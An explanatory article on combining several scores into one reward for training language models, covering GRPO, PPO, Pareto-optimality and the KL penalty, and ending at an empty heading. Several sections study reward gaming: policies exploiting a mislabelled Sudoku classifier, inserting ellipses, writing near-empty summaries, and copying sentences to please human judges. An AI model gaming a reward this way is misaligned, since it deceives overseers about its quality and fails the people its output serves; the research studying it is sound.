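# Weighted-sum rewards in language model training and how models game them

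## How several scores become one reward

A weighted-sum reward combines scores for several qualities of a text into a single number. Developers who train a language model by trial and error usually want its answers to meet several goals, such as being correct, short and laid out in a given format. They score each quality separately, multiply each score by a weight, add up the products, and train the model to produce answers with a high total. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes fixed weighted sums as the usual way to balance aims such as helpfulness, harmlessness, brevity and factual accuracy.

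### From a prompt to an update

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different responses. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over all possible responses $o$ to a prompt $q$, which researchers call the policy and write as $\pi(o \mid q)$.

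Models first learn by imitation, predicting the next token in a huge body of text and then in a smaller set of example answers. Often, though, developers have no examples to imitate, only a way to check responses, such as whether the final answer to an equation is right, whether a program passes its tests, or which of two replies a reader prefers. Reinforcement learning can work from the check alone. The model, called the policy, produces responses, a scoring procedure gives each one a number (the reward), and an optimisation step adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable. Yang and colleagues note that the reward typically arrives only when the response is complete, and every earlier step earns zero.

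Two recipes for the optimisation step dominate current practice. One is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and used again for the reasoning models of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For each question the policy writes a group of $G$ responses, which receive the rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$. The advantage of response $i$ is then

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

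where $\bar r$ is the average of the group's rewards and $\sigma_r$ is their standard deviation. The advantage measures how far the response scored above or below the group's average, in units of that standard deviation. Suppose the policy answers a question four times and gets it right once, for rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.

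Every token in a response gets that response's advantage. The update raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of tokens with a negative one. A clipping rule limits the size of these changes. Once a token's probability has moved by more than a set ratio since sampling, moving it further in the same direction no longer improves the objective. The objective also subtracts a penalty for drifting from a reference model. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, using 16 responses to each of 32 questions at every step.

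Adding a constant to every reward in a group doesn't change the advantages in GRPO. Neither does multiplying every reward by the same positive factor, so only the ratios between the weights matter, not their absolute size. If all the responses in a group score the same, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that question. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation produces larger advantages for questions that the policy nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. For example, a single right answer among sixteen has an advantage of 3.87, compared with 1 for each right answer when eight of the sixteen are right.

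The other dominant method is the older Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO. It measures advantage against a baseline from a second network, the value model, which learns during training to predict the reward. According to *DeepSeekMath*, the value model is typically about as large as the policy and adds a substantial memory and computing burden, which GRPO avoids by using the group's average reward as the baseline. For a reward made of several terms, the choice between PPO and GRPO changes little at the outset, because both algorithms take one number per response.

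### Adding the terms

The weighted sum supplies that number:

$$R = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots + w_K r_K$$

Each $r_k$ is the score on one term, and each $w_k$ is its nominal weight, the coefficient the designer puts in front of it. The result is a scalarised reward, where "scalar" means a single number.

Some terms are rules that a program can check, such as whether the final answer matches the known solution or whether the response keeps to a format. Others come from a learned reward model, a network that developers train on pairs of responses in which a person or another AI has marked the better one. A judge model is a language model that grades the response directly. Yang and colleagues warn that judges tend to favour long answers, are swayed by the order of the candidates, and are unreliable on complicated questions of fact. Another term is the divergence from a reference model, which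 measures a distance between two policies. *On Multi-objective Policy Optimization as a Tool for Reinforcement Learning* (Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues, 2021) treats staying close to an earlier policy as one more objective, and shows that several existing methods amount to a linear sum of that objective and the task reward.

R1-Zero used about the simplest sum possible, one point for accuracy plus one for format, with equal weights. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used three terms for mathematics problems: accuracy, conciseness and clarity, each scored 0 or 1 by rule. Its "accuracy-focused" baseline gave accuracy a weight of 0.5 and the other two 0.25 each. Despite the label, a correct answer that fails on conciseness and clarity earns 0.5, the same as a wrong answer that passes on both. The "efficiency-focused"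 baseline gave accuracy 0.25 and the other two 0.375 each, so the short, clear, wrong answer earns 0.75 and the correct but rambling one earns 0.25. An answer that is correct, concise and clear still earns the most reward under either set of weights, and whether a policy drifts towards short wrong answers depends on how hard each term is to satisfy.

Developers add the scores mainly because, in general, no single policy maximises all of them at once. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) makes this point by writing the task as $N$ simultaneous maximisations, one for each reward, and calls the weighted sum the "dominant practical workaround". Separate scores also leave some pairs of responses unranked, such as when one answer is more accurate and the other is more polite. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues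 (2026) call such pairs incomparable and argue that a human judge who declines to choose between them is giving useful information about where the objectives conflict. A weighted sum loses this information because it treats every pair as either ranked or tied.

Sums are also easy to reason about. The expected value of a weighted sum equals the weighted sum of the expected values, so a developer can plot the average of each term separately and see how much each contributes to the total. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026) builds its formal objective on this identity. To reward another quality, the developer adds a term and a weight.

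Abdolmaleki and colleagues point out that a term's influence on the result depends on its scale as well as its nominal weight, so its effective weight can be far from the one the designer chose. Adding the terms also loses information. With two equally weighted terms, responses that score (1, 0) and (0, 1) both total 0.5. In a group made up of such responses, every advantage is zero, even though each response does very well on one term and very badly on the other. Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, measured this kind of cancellation on continuous-control benchmarks, which are very different from language models. Combining the objectives before the optimisation step removed 60 to 65 per cent of the total size of the advantages, and in 36 to 53 per cent of training steps the objectives pushed the parameters in opposing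 directions.

### Pareto-optimality and what a linear sum can miss

One policy dominates another if its expected score is at least as high on every term and higher on at least one. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy dominates it, which means that any improvement on one term lowers the score on another. The expected scores of all Pareto-optimal policies form the Pareto front. Which point on the front is best depends on the developer's priorities, but a policy below the front could be improved on at least one term without lowering its score on any other.

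A frequent complaint about weighted sums is that they cannot reach parts of the Pareto front. Lu and colleagues write that fixed linear weights "provably" fail to capture fronts that are not convex. For example, suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and two terms score them for completeness and brevity. The long response scores (1, 0), the short one (0, 1), and a middling one (0.4, 0.4). None dominates another, so all three are on the front. If completeness has weight $w$ and brevity has weight $1 - w$, the long response totals $w$, the short one $1 - w$, and the middling one 0.4 for any $w$. Since $w$ and $1 - w$ cannot both be below 0.5, the middling response never has the highest total.

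GRPO would also penalize the middling response. With equal weights and one response of each type in the group, the long and short responses each total 0.5 and the middling one totals 0.4. GRPO divides each response's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation. That deviation is tiny here, so a gap of a tenth of a point produces advantages of +0.71 for the long and short responses and −1.41 for the middling one.

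On a graph with completeness on one axis and brevity on the other, each choice of weights corresponds to the slope of a straight line. Maximising the weighted sum means moving that line outwards until it reaches the last available point. Depending on the slope, that point is the long response, the short one, or both in a tie. The middling response lies below the straight line joining those two, so no choice of weights selects it.

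The argument so far treats the three responses as the only options, but a policy is a distribution over responses, so it can mix them. A policy that gives the long response half the time and the short one the other half has an expected score of (0.5, 0.5), which beats the middling response's (0.4, 0.4) on both terms. Always giving the middling response is therefore not Pareto-optimal among policies that may randomise, and failing to select it is not a flaw of the linear sum. More generally, mixing any two policies can produce any expected score on the line segment between theirs, so the set of attainable expected scores is convex.

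Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, cite a 2022 proof that linear sums can find every Pareto-optimal policy when policies may randomise. They also give a counterexample for deterministic policies, which always make the same choice in the same situation. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that, for one class of decision problems, the attainable scores fill a polytope, a solid with flat faces, whose corners correspond to deterministic policies. The paper builds optimal trade-offs among $K$ objectives by mixing at most $K$ of those policies. For language models, Zhong, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Panacea*, prove that a linear sum recovers the whole front if the model can represent every distribution over responses and training reaches the maximum for each set of weights. They consider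 both assumptions easy to satisfy. The second seems optimistic for a network with billions of parameters, although the fronts they found in experiments with up to ten preference dimensions were convex, as the theorem predicts.

The complaint holds for a fixed list of responses and for a model that always returns its most probable text, but not in general for policies that sample. Lu and colleagues also argue that the relationship between a network's parameters and its scores is so nonlinear that training with fixed weights gets stuck before reaching the front. That may well be right, but it is a problem with the search, which changing the reward formula does not by itself fix. The results of Ambadkar and colleagues suggest that the search can be improved while keeping the weights linear. They applied the weights later in the computation and added a term that pushes the policy to behave differently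 under different weights. With both changes, they found broader fronts than earlier methods had.

Reaching every point in principle is still a long way from steering towards the one you want. In the example, equal weights give every mixture of long and short responses the same total of 0.5. The half-and-half policy is optimal, and so is a policy that only ever writes long responses. Raise the weight on completeness to 0.51 and the best policy writes nothing but long responses; lower it to 0.49 and it writes nothing but short ones. The weight behaves like a switch where the designer probably expected a dial. Qiu and colleagues make the general point that the solutions of a linear sum respond poorly to stated preferences, even among policies that randomise. (A penalty for drift from the reference model softens the jump.)

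The half-and-half policy scores (0.5, 0.5) on average, but each reader gets a single response that is either complete and far too long or brief and empty. If the goal was a tolerable response every time, the middling response was the right choice and the weighted sum of these two scores is the wrong objective. Changing the formula helps only if the new formula applies to each response separately. For example, multiplying the two scores of each response gives the long and short ones 0 and the middling one 0.16. A rule that uses averages, such as "maximise whichever expected score is lower", still favours the mixture, by 0.5 to 0.4.

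### Reward gaming

Every reward is a proxy for some purpose, and a policy can raise the reward while failing to achieve that purpose. This is reward gaming, which many authors call reward hacking. The standard example is a boat in a racing game that circles in one spot to collect power-ups and never finishes the course.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the idea its first formal definition. Take two reward functions, for instance the true one and the proxy that stands in for it during training, and let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the expected rewards of policy $\pi$ under each. The pair is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

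$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

A proxy reward and a true reward are hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy while lowering the true reward. If no two policies allow this, the pair is unhackable.

Their running example is itself a weighted sum. A robot cleans some of three rooms, and the true values of a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen are 1, 1.5 and 2. The designer simplifies this to a proxy that gives a reward of 1 for each clean room. If the robot can only clean a room or leave it, the simplification is harmless, because no set of rooms scores higher than another by the proxy but has a lower true value. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the true and proxy rewards become a hackable pair. Cleaning the attic and bedroom then scores 2 by the proxy, against 1 for the kitchen alone, but has a true value of 2.5, against 3 for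 the kitchen.

Harmless cases of this kind disappear once policies can randomise. With the earlier values of 1, 1.5 and 2, compare a robot that cleans only the kitchen with one that always cleans the attic and also cleans the bedroom one day in five. The proxy gives the kitchen robot 1 and the other 1.2, but their true values are 2 and 1.3. The main theorem of Skalse and colleagues is that, over the set of all randomising policies, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them is trivial, meaning that it gives all policies the same value. The result also holds for the set of policies within any fixed distance of the proxy's optimum, so considering only good policies does not help. A genuinely different, unhackable proxy is guaranteed to exist only when the list of policies is finite.

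The proof is short for policies that can remember what they have done so far, as a language model can because the text it has already written is part of its input. Suppose two non-trivial rewards are unhackable. Take all the mixtures of a policy that is best by both rewards and one that is worst by both. Any other policy matches one of these mixtures by the first reward and one by the second. If those were different mixtures, a mixture halfway between them would score higher than the policy by one reward and lower by the other, which the assumption forbids. The two mixtures must therefore be the same for every policy, so the two rewards rank all policies alike.

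If the terms can vary independently, two weighted sums rank all policies the same way only when their weights are in the same proportion. Any error that changes the proportion, however slight, leaves room for gaming. Suppose the right weights on two terms are 0.5 and 0.5, but the designer writes 0.6 and 0.4. Under the right weights, a one-point gain on the first term makes up for a loss of up to one point on the second. Under the written weights, it makes up for a loss of up to 1.5 points. Any change that loses between 1 and 1.5 points on the second term for each point gained on the first therefore raises the reward and makes the policy worse. For example, moving from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.7, 0.25) raises the total from 0.50 to 0.52 under the written weights but lowers it from 0.50 to 0.475 under the right ones.

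Slightly wrong weights tend to do little harm. If all terms run from 0 to 1 and training finds the best policy by the written weights, the true total of that policy falls short of the best possible by at most the sum of the errors in the weights. That limit is 0.2 in the example, and would be 0.02 if the designer had written 0.51 and 0.49. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict and say that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes both their definition and a later one by Laidlaw and colleagues, which requires actual harm. Under the later definition, a proxy is hackable if it correlates with the true reward under the reference policy, but the policy that maximises it is worse, by the true reward, than the reference policy. A small error in the weights will seldom make a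 reward hackable in this sense.

The reassurance depends on each term measuring what it is meant to measure. In *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022) show what goes wrong when a term does not. They use "gaming" for models that earn high rewards while their text shows undesirable patterns. They avoid "hacking" because it also covers tampering with the machinery that computes the reward, which they do not study. They trace the undesirable patterns to mislabelled examples, accidental correlations in the reward model's training data, and kinds of text that those data do not cover.

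Their cleanest experiment uses Sudoku grids as text. The policy completes a partial grid, and the reward is a classifier's estimate of the probability that the finished grid is valid. They trained the classifier on a million grids, including 500 invalid ones that they deliberately labelled "valid". Those 500 all ended in the digit 7, and no other grid in the set did. The classifier was right on 99.3 per cent of the test grids, but it also accepted every one of 1,000 invalid grids that ended in 7. During reinforcement learning, the average reward rose above 0.8, but about 85 per cent of the policy's grids ended in 7, and fewer than 15 per cent were valid at any point in training. A policy trained only to imitate the "valid" examples, including the mislabelled ones, produced valid grids 74.7 per cent of the time. A reward model's test error is thus a poor guide to whether it is safe to train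 against, because training pushes the policy towards the rare outputs that the reward model misjudges.

Real text gave similar results. In a translation task, human experts had marked 98.3 per cent of the ellipses ("...") in the data as free of error. Pang and colleagues trained a reward model on these marks, then used it to train a translation model. By the end of training, more than three quarters of the translations contained an ellipsis. The model's score on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with human translations, never exceeded 21.0, compared with 23.1 for a model trained by imitation. The training included a penalty for drift, but it did not prevent these problems.

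In another experiment they rewarded a summariser only for faithfulness to the source articles. More than 90 per cent of the summaries were at most two tokens long. The shortest summary in the classifier's training data had seven tokens, so the data didn't show how to score shorter ones, and such a short summary has little room for false claims. A natural fix is to add a term that rewards coverage of the articles, weighted against faithfulness. That prevents empty summaries, but Yang and colleagues caution that each added component also gives the policy something new to exploit.

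## The penalty for drifting from a reference model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method behind the first widely used chat assistants, trains on a reward with two terms. One is a preference score from a reward model that has learned from people's choices. The other is a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the policy's own starting point. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, gave response $o$ to prompt $q$ the reward

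$$R(q,o) = r(q,o) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(o \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o \mid q)}$$

where $r$ is the preference score, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model and $\beta$ the nominal weight of the penalty. A response that is twice as probable under the policy as under the reference model costs $0.69\beta$, and one that is half as probable earns $0.69\beta$.

The average of this log-ratio over the policy's own responses is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL:

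$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_o \pi(o \mid q) \log \frac{\pi(o \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o \mid q)}$$

The KL divergence between the policy and the reference model is zero if the two models are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. If the policy always writes one response that the reference model writes half the time, the divergence is log 2, or 0.69 nats. If the reference model writes that response once in a thousand attempts, the divergence is 6.9 nats. The divergence adds up over tokens, so a 500-token answer can drift by 10 nats through changes that average 0.02 nats per token.

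Ziegler and colleagues had three reasons for the penalty. It encourages varied output and keeps that output close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. They also relied on it to keep text coherent and on topic in their writing tasks, where people judged only whether a continuation was happy or vividly descriptive.

### How far the best policy can drift

The policy that maximises this reward has a simple form, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives in a few lines. For a single prompt, the task is to choose the probabilities $\pi(o)$ that maximise

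$$\sum_o \pi(o)\, r(o) - \beta \sum_o \pi(o) \log \frac{\pi(o)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o)}$$

subject to the probabilities adding up to 1. Adding a multiplier $\lambda$ for that constraint and setting the derivative with respect to each $\pi(o)$ to zero gives

$$r(o) - \beta \left( \log \frac{\pi(o)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o)} + 1 \right) + \lambda = 0$$

and solving for $\pi(o)$ gives

$$\pi^*(o) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(o)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(o)}{\beta}\right)$$

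where $Z$ scales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The best policy is therefore the reference model with each response reweighted by its score. Two responses with equal scores keep their original odds. If one scores a full point more than the other and $\beta$ is 0.1, the odds shift in its favour by a factor of $e^{10}$, about 22,000.

A limit on the drift follows from the fact that the best policy must do at least as well as the reference model, which pays no penalty. The penalty can't exceed the gain in average score, so

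$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \frac{r_{\max} - \bar r_{\text{ref}}}{\beta}$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible score and $\bar r_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's average. If scores run from 0 to 1, the reference model averages close to 0 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the limit is 10 nats.

A limit of 10 nats lets a policy drift far from the reference model. In best-of-$n$ sampling, a program draws $n$ responses from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the divergence of the result as $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which reaches 10 nats at about $n = 60{,}000$.

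The exact optimum stops a little short of this. With the same scores and weight, its divergence is never more than 6.7 nats, about the same as from choosing the best of 2,200 responses. The divergence is largest when the reference model writes a response worth 1 about once in 2,450 attempts and otherwise writes responses worth 0. The optimal policy then writes the rare response nine times out of ten. If that response is a trick that fools the scorer, a weight of 0.1 does little to prevent it. Raising $\beta$ to 1 would limit the trick to about one response in 900, but it would limit an equally rare good answer just as much.

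The penalty's effect depends on the ratio of $\beta$ to the spread of the scores. Ziegler and colleagues scaled their reward model so that its scores had mean 0 and variance 1 on the reference model's text, but they set no maximum score, and without one the formula gives no limit on drift.

*DeepSeek-R1* explains that PPO puts the penalty inside the reward, token by token, whereas GRPO puts it directly in the loss. In GRPO, dividing by the group's standard deviation rescales the score but not the penalty. If one response in sixteen is right, the standard deviation is 0.24. Dividing by it makes the score count about four times as much, so a $\beta$ of 0.1 has the same effect relative to the score as 0.024 would have without the division.

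### Early coefficients and a flipped sign

Ziegler and colleagues used the 774-million-parameter GPT-2, with a $\beta$ of 0.1 for summaries of news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. Runs with the same $\beta$ sometimes ended at quite different divergences, so in the writing tasks they set a target for the divergence instead. A controller raised $\beta$ when the policy was over the target and lowered it when the policy was under, by at most 2 per cent at a time. The targets were 6 nats for descriptive text and 10 for happy text, in continuations only 24 tokens long.

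Without the penalty, a model trained on an automatic sentiment score lost its fluency and produced strings like "easily easily easily". People preferred the happy continuations of a model trained with the penalty to those of the original model 88 per cent of the time.

The penalty did much less to stop the policy from exploiting the people who judged its output. The news summariser ended up copying whole sentences from the article 98 per cent of the time, and people still preferred its summaries to human-written ones in 84 per cent of comparisons. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some judges checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy. The original model already copied some of the time, so the policy could copy more often without drifting far from it.

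"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" describes a bug that flipped the sign of the reward, which would usually have produced incoherent text. The bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, and the model sought negative sentiment while still writing natural language. Presumably the penalty was part of the reward, so its sign was flipped twice and ended up unchanged. A KL penalty keeps text fluent even when the rest of the reward favors the opposite of what was intended. The human judges had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit continuations, so the model soon wrote only those, however innocent the prompt. The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem after it had finished.

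OpenAI's InstructGPT, which *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) introduced, added a third term:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[ r(q,o) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(o \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o \mid q)} \right] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{pretrain}}\left[ \log \pi(x) \right]$$

The new term rewards the policy for assigning high probability to ordinary text $x$ from GPT-3's original training data. OpenAI added it because reinforcement learning had made the model worse at public benchmarks such as SQuADv2 and DROP, which test reading comprehension. The coefficients were $\beta = 0.02$ and $\gamma = 27.8$. Their sizes don't show which term has more influence, because the terms have different scales and apply to different data. OpenAI also tried other values of $\beta$. It got poor results with 0 and 2, and the best values were around 0.01 to 0.02.

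No choice of $\beta$ could change how the preference score weighed helpfulness against truthfulness and harmlessness. Labellers prioritised helpfulness when they compared responses for the training data, but OpenAI asked them to prioritise truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. The reward model's single score therefore reflected different priorities from those used to judge the policy.

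### Better answers or an earlier stop

Gao and colleagues tested whether the penalty improves the true quality of responses or only limits how far training goes. Human judgments were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised policies against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

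The gold score rose at first, reached a peak and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising. With $d$ for the square root of the divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the proxy's size and training data. Larger proxies had a smaller $b$, so the decline was less severe. They chose the best-of-$n$ formula on data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train on preference pairs directly, without a separate reward model.

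In Gao and colleagues' experiments, policies at the same divergence from the starting model had the same gold score, whatever the KL penalty. A stronger penalty only made the score level off sooner, which they compare to stopping training early. The penalty also raised the proxy score at a given divergence, so it widened the gap between apparent and true quality. They therefore set the penalty to zero in their other experiments, though they warn that the result may be particularly sensitive to training settings.

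This is compatible with InstructGPT's poor results at $\beta = 0$, since a run of fixed length with no penalty to slow it may go past the peak in true quality. A developer who can measure true quality during training can stop at the peak without a penalty, but preference scores exist largely because measuring true quality is expensive. PPO also limits drift indirectly, by restricting how far each update moves from the previous policy. Gao and colleagues could not explain why this indirect limit seemed to cause less overoptimisation than the explicit penalty.

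They also found that reinforcement learning moves a model much further from its start, measured by KL divergence, than best-of-$n$ sampling does for the same improvement. A trained policy 10 nats from its start has therefore usually exploited the reward less than best-of-60,000 sampling, which has about the same divergence. But they also point out that a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially while adding little KL.

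Another possible repair is to collect new human judgments as the policy changes and retrain the reward model on them. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up, their formula predicts that splitting the training into $k$ such rounds adds $b\,d \log k$ to the final gold score. They did not test this prediction.

### When reward errors have heavy tails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, asked what kinds of error in the reward a KL penalty can cope with at all. They write the proxy score $U$ as the true value $V$ plus an error $X$. The answer depends on how quickly extreme errors become rare. The error is heavy-tailed if

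$$\lim_{x \to \infty} e^{tx} \Pr(X > x) = \infty \quad \text{for all } t > 0,$$

that is, if the probability of an error above $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential.

Suppose that under the reference model the probability of an error above $x$ is $1/x^3$. An error above 1,000 then occurs once in a billion responses. Consider a policy that makes such errors once in a thousand responses and otherwise behaves like the reference model. Its average score is about 1.5 points higher, and its divergence from the reference model is 0.013 nats. With $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty is about a thousandth of a point. A policy that makes errors above a million once in ten thousand responses gains about 150 points, with a divergence of 0.003 nats. In both cases nearly all the responses are what the reference model would have written, so the true value hardly changes.

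Light tails prevent this. If the probability of an error above $x$ is $e^{-x}$, a model that produces errors above 1,000 in one of every thousand responses raises the average error by one point and increases the KL divergence by about one nat. Targeting even rarer errors doesn't reduce the divergence needed for a one-point gain.

Kwa and colleagues prove that, if the score is heavy-tailed under the reference model, then for any average score and any positive limit on divergence, some policy exceeds that score while staying below that limit. The proof covers language models because writing a token only adds it to the text and the score depends only on the finished text. They call the result catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

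They also prove that, under stronger assumptions, the true value of the optimal policy grows without limit as $\beta$ shrinks to zero. This requires that the error and the true value are independent and both light-tailed, that the true value has no upper limit, and that the score has a continuous distribution. Independence is essential. Suppose that true value follows a normal distribution, and that the scorer judges very good and very bad responses perfectly but makes errors on mediocre ones. Even if those errors average zero, the highest scores go mostly to mediocre responses with large positive errors. Selecting for ever higher scores then brings the average true value back to where it began.

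To see which case applies in practice, they used two open reward models to score 30,000 random token sequences and 16,000 texts by a chat model. The scores looked light-tailed overall, though one test was ambiguous. They also searched for sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that used the best one they found in 1 per cent of its responses would drift by 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 points. The search covered a tiny part of the more than $10^{2000}$ possible sequences, so it cannot rule out others that would raise the reward more.

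Light tails don't explain the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues think it probably happens because error and true value are not independent, since whatever earns an undeserved high score also tends to make the response worse. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why training on imperfect rewards succeeds. The theorem shows that bad policies with low divergence exist, but not that training finds them.

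Putting fixed limits on the score prevents the catastrophic case, but the model can still use the once-in-2,450 trick. In a weighted sum, every term needs such limits, because one heavy-tailed term makes the total heavy-tailed, however small its weight, unless another term offsets its extremes. Clipping a term is safe only if its extreme values are errors. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent that would learn to ignore very large gains and losses if its reward were clipped.

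### Recipes that drop the penalty

Many developers now train reasoning models without this penalty. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, calls removing it common practice and says that doing so led to neither overoptimisation nor instability. *BFS-PO* (2026) notes that DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO, also omits the penalty.

Some developers want more exploration. *Learning When to Think* (2026) trains a model to decide when to answer quickly and when to stop reasoning early, which the starting model rarely does, so a penalty for departing from that model would work against the aim. Others are short of memory. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) dropped the reference model because its two H100 processors could not hold it alongside the policy. The original case for the penalty is also weaker in this kind of training. Ziegler and colleagues wanted to keep the policy within the range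 of text that a learned reward model could judge, whereas a rule that checks the final answer to an equation has no such range. (It can have loopholes.)

Some recent work still uses the penalty. *iGRPO* (2026) keeps it for mathematics, while *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that different domains benefit from different strengths, with a weak penalty or none for mathematics. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO without a penalty collapsed when rewards were sparse, and its error rate rose during training. However, the missing penalty measured drift from the policy that had just produced the training samples, so the result mainly supports making small policy updates rather than staying close to the starting model.

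In *Where to Look* (2026), reinforcement learning made a model worse at moving through a scene to reach a target viewpoint. The model succeeded 24.8 per cent of the time before training, but afterwards only 15.0 per cent with a $\beta$ of 0.05 and 9.4 per cent with a $\beta$ of 0.01. The stronger penalty limited the damage, much as stopping training early would have.

### Estimating the divergence

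Developers who keep the term have to estimate it, because the exact divergence is a sum over every possible response. They usually estimate it token by token, from the responses that the policy has just written. Let $\rho$ be the reference model's probability for a token divided by the policy's. The three common estimators are

$$k_1 = -\log \rho, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2} (\log \rho)^2, \qquad k_3 = \rho - 1 - \log \rho.$$

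Suppose there are only two tokens. The policy gives each a probability of 0.5, and the reference model gives them 0.25 and 0.75. The true divergence is 0.144 nats. For the two tokens, $k_1$ is 0.693 and −0.405, and $k_3$ is 0.193 and 0.095. Both pairs average 0.144, but $k_3$ varies much less and is never negative, which makes it appealing. The average of $k_2$ is slightly too high, at 0.161.

An accurate estimate of the divergence can still push the parameters in the wrong direction, because training uses the estimate's gradient, not its value. *KDRL* (2025) points out that $k_3$ in the loss has the right average value but the wrong average gradient, while the reverse is true of $k_2$. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compared $k_1$ and $k_3$, each in the reward and in the loss, by training two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on mathematics.

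| Estimator | Place | Average gradient | Result in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | reward | correct | stable, best accuracy |
| $k_1$ | loss | zero | often unstable |
| $k_3$ | reward | wrong | partial or complete collapse |
| $k_3$ | loss | that of the opposite divergence | stable, lower accuracy |

The gradient of $k_1$ in the loss averages to zero because the policy's probabilities always add up to 1, so raising some lowers others by the same total. This penalty therefore adds noise to training without restraining the policy's drift from the reference model. GRPO's standard choice, $k_3$ in the loss, acts on each token like the forward divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, which averages over the reference model's output instead of the policy's.

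With a $\beta$ of 0.05, replacing $k_3$ in the loss with $k_1$ in the reward improved the Qwen model's accuracy by a relative 6 per cent on mathematics and 19 per cent on science questions outside its training. For the Llama model, the gains were 16 per cent and 4 per cent. In both of these stable set-ups, a smaller $\beta$ gave higher accuracy. The penalty was more useful in asynchronous training, where the responses come from an older copy of the policy. Shah and colleagues found that either set-up, with a $\beta$ of only 0.005, steadied asynchronous runs that were unstable without a penalty.

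The standard choice also puts no limit on how hard the penalty can push. *iGRPO* shows that the penalty pushes a token's log-probability up with a force of $\beta(\rho - 1)$. If the reference model gives a token a probability of 0.1 and the policy gives it 0.001, $\rho$ is 100 and the force is $99\beta$. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that such unbounded pushes make training noisy and unstable, and corrects for them by weighting the estimate by the ratio of the current policy's probability to that of the policy that generated the sample. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) also found $k_3$ unstable, and chose $k_2$. It studies diffusion models, which do not generate text from left to right, and uses ratios for whole sequences, which can be far more extreme than ratios for single tokens. That may be why it is more critical of $k_3$ than Shah and colleagues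 are.

### Loss of diversity

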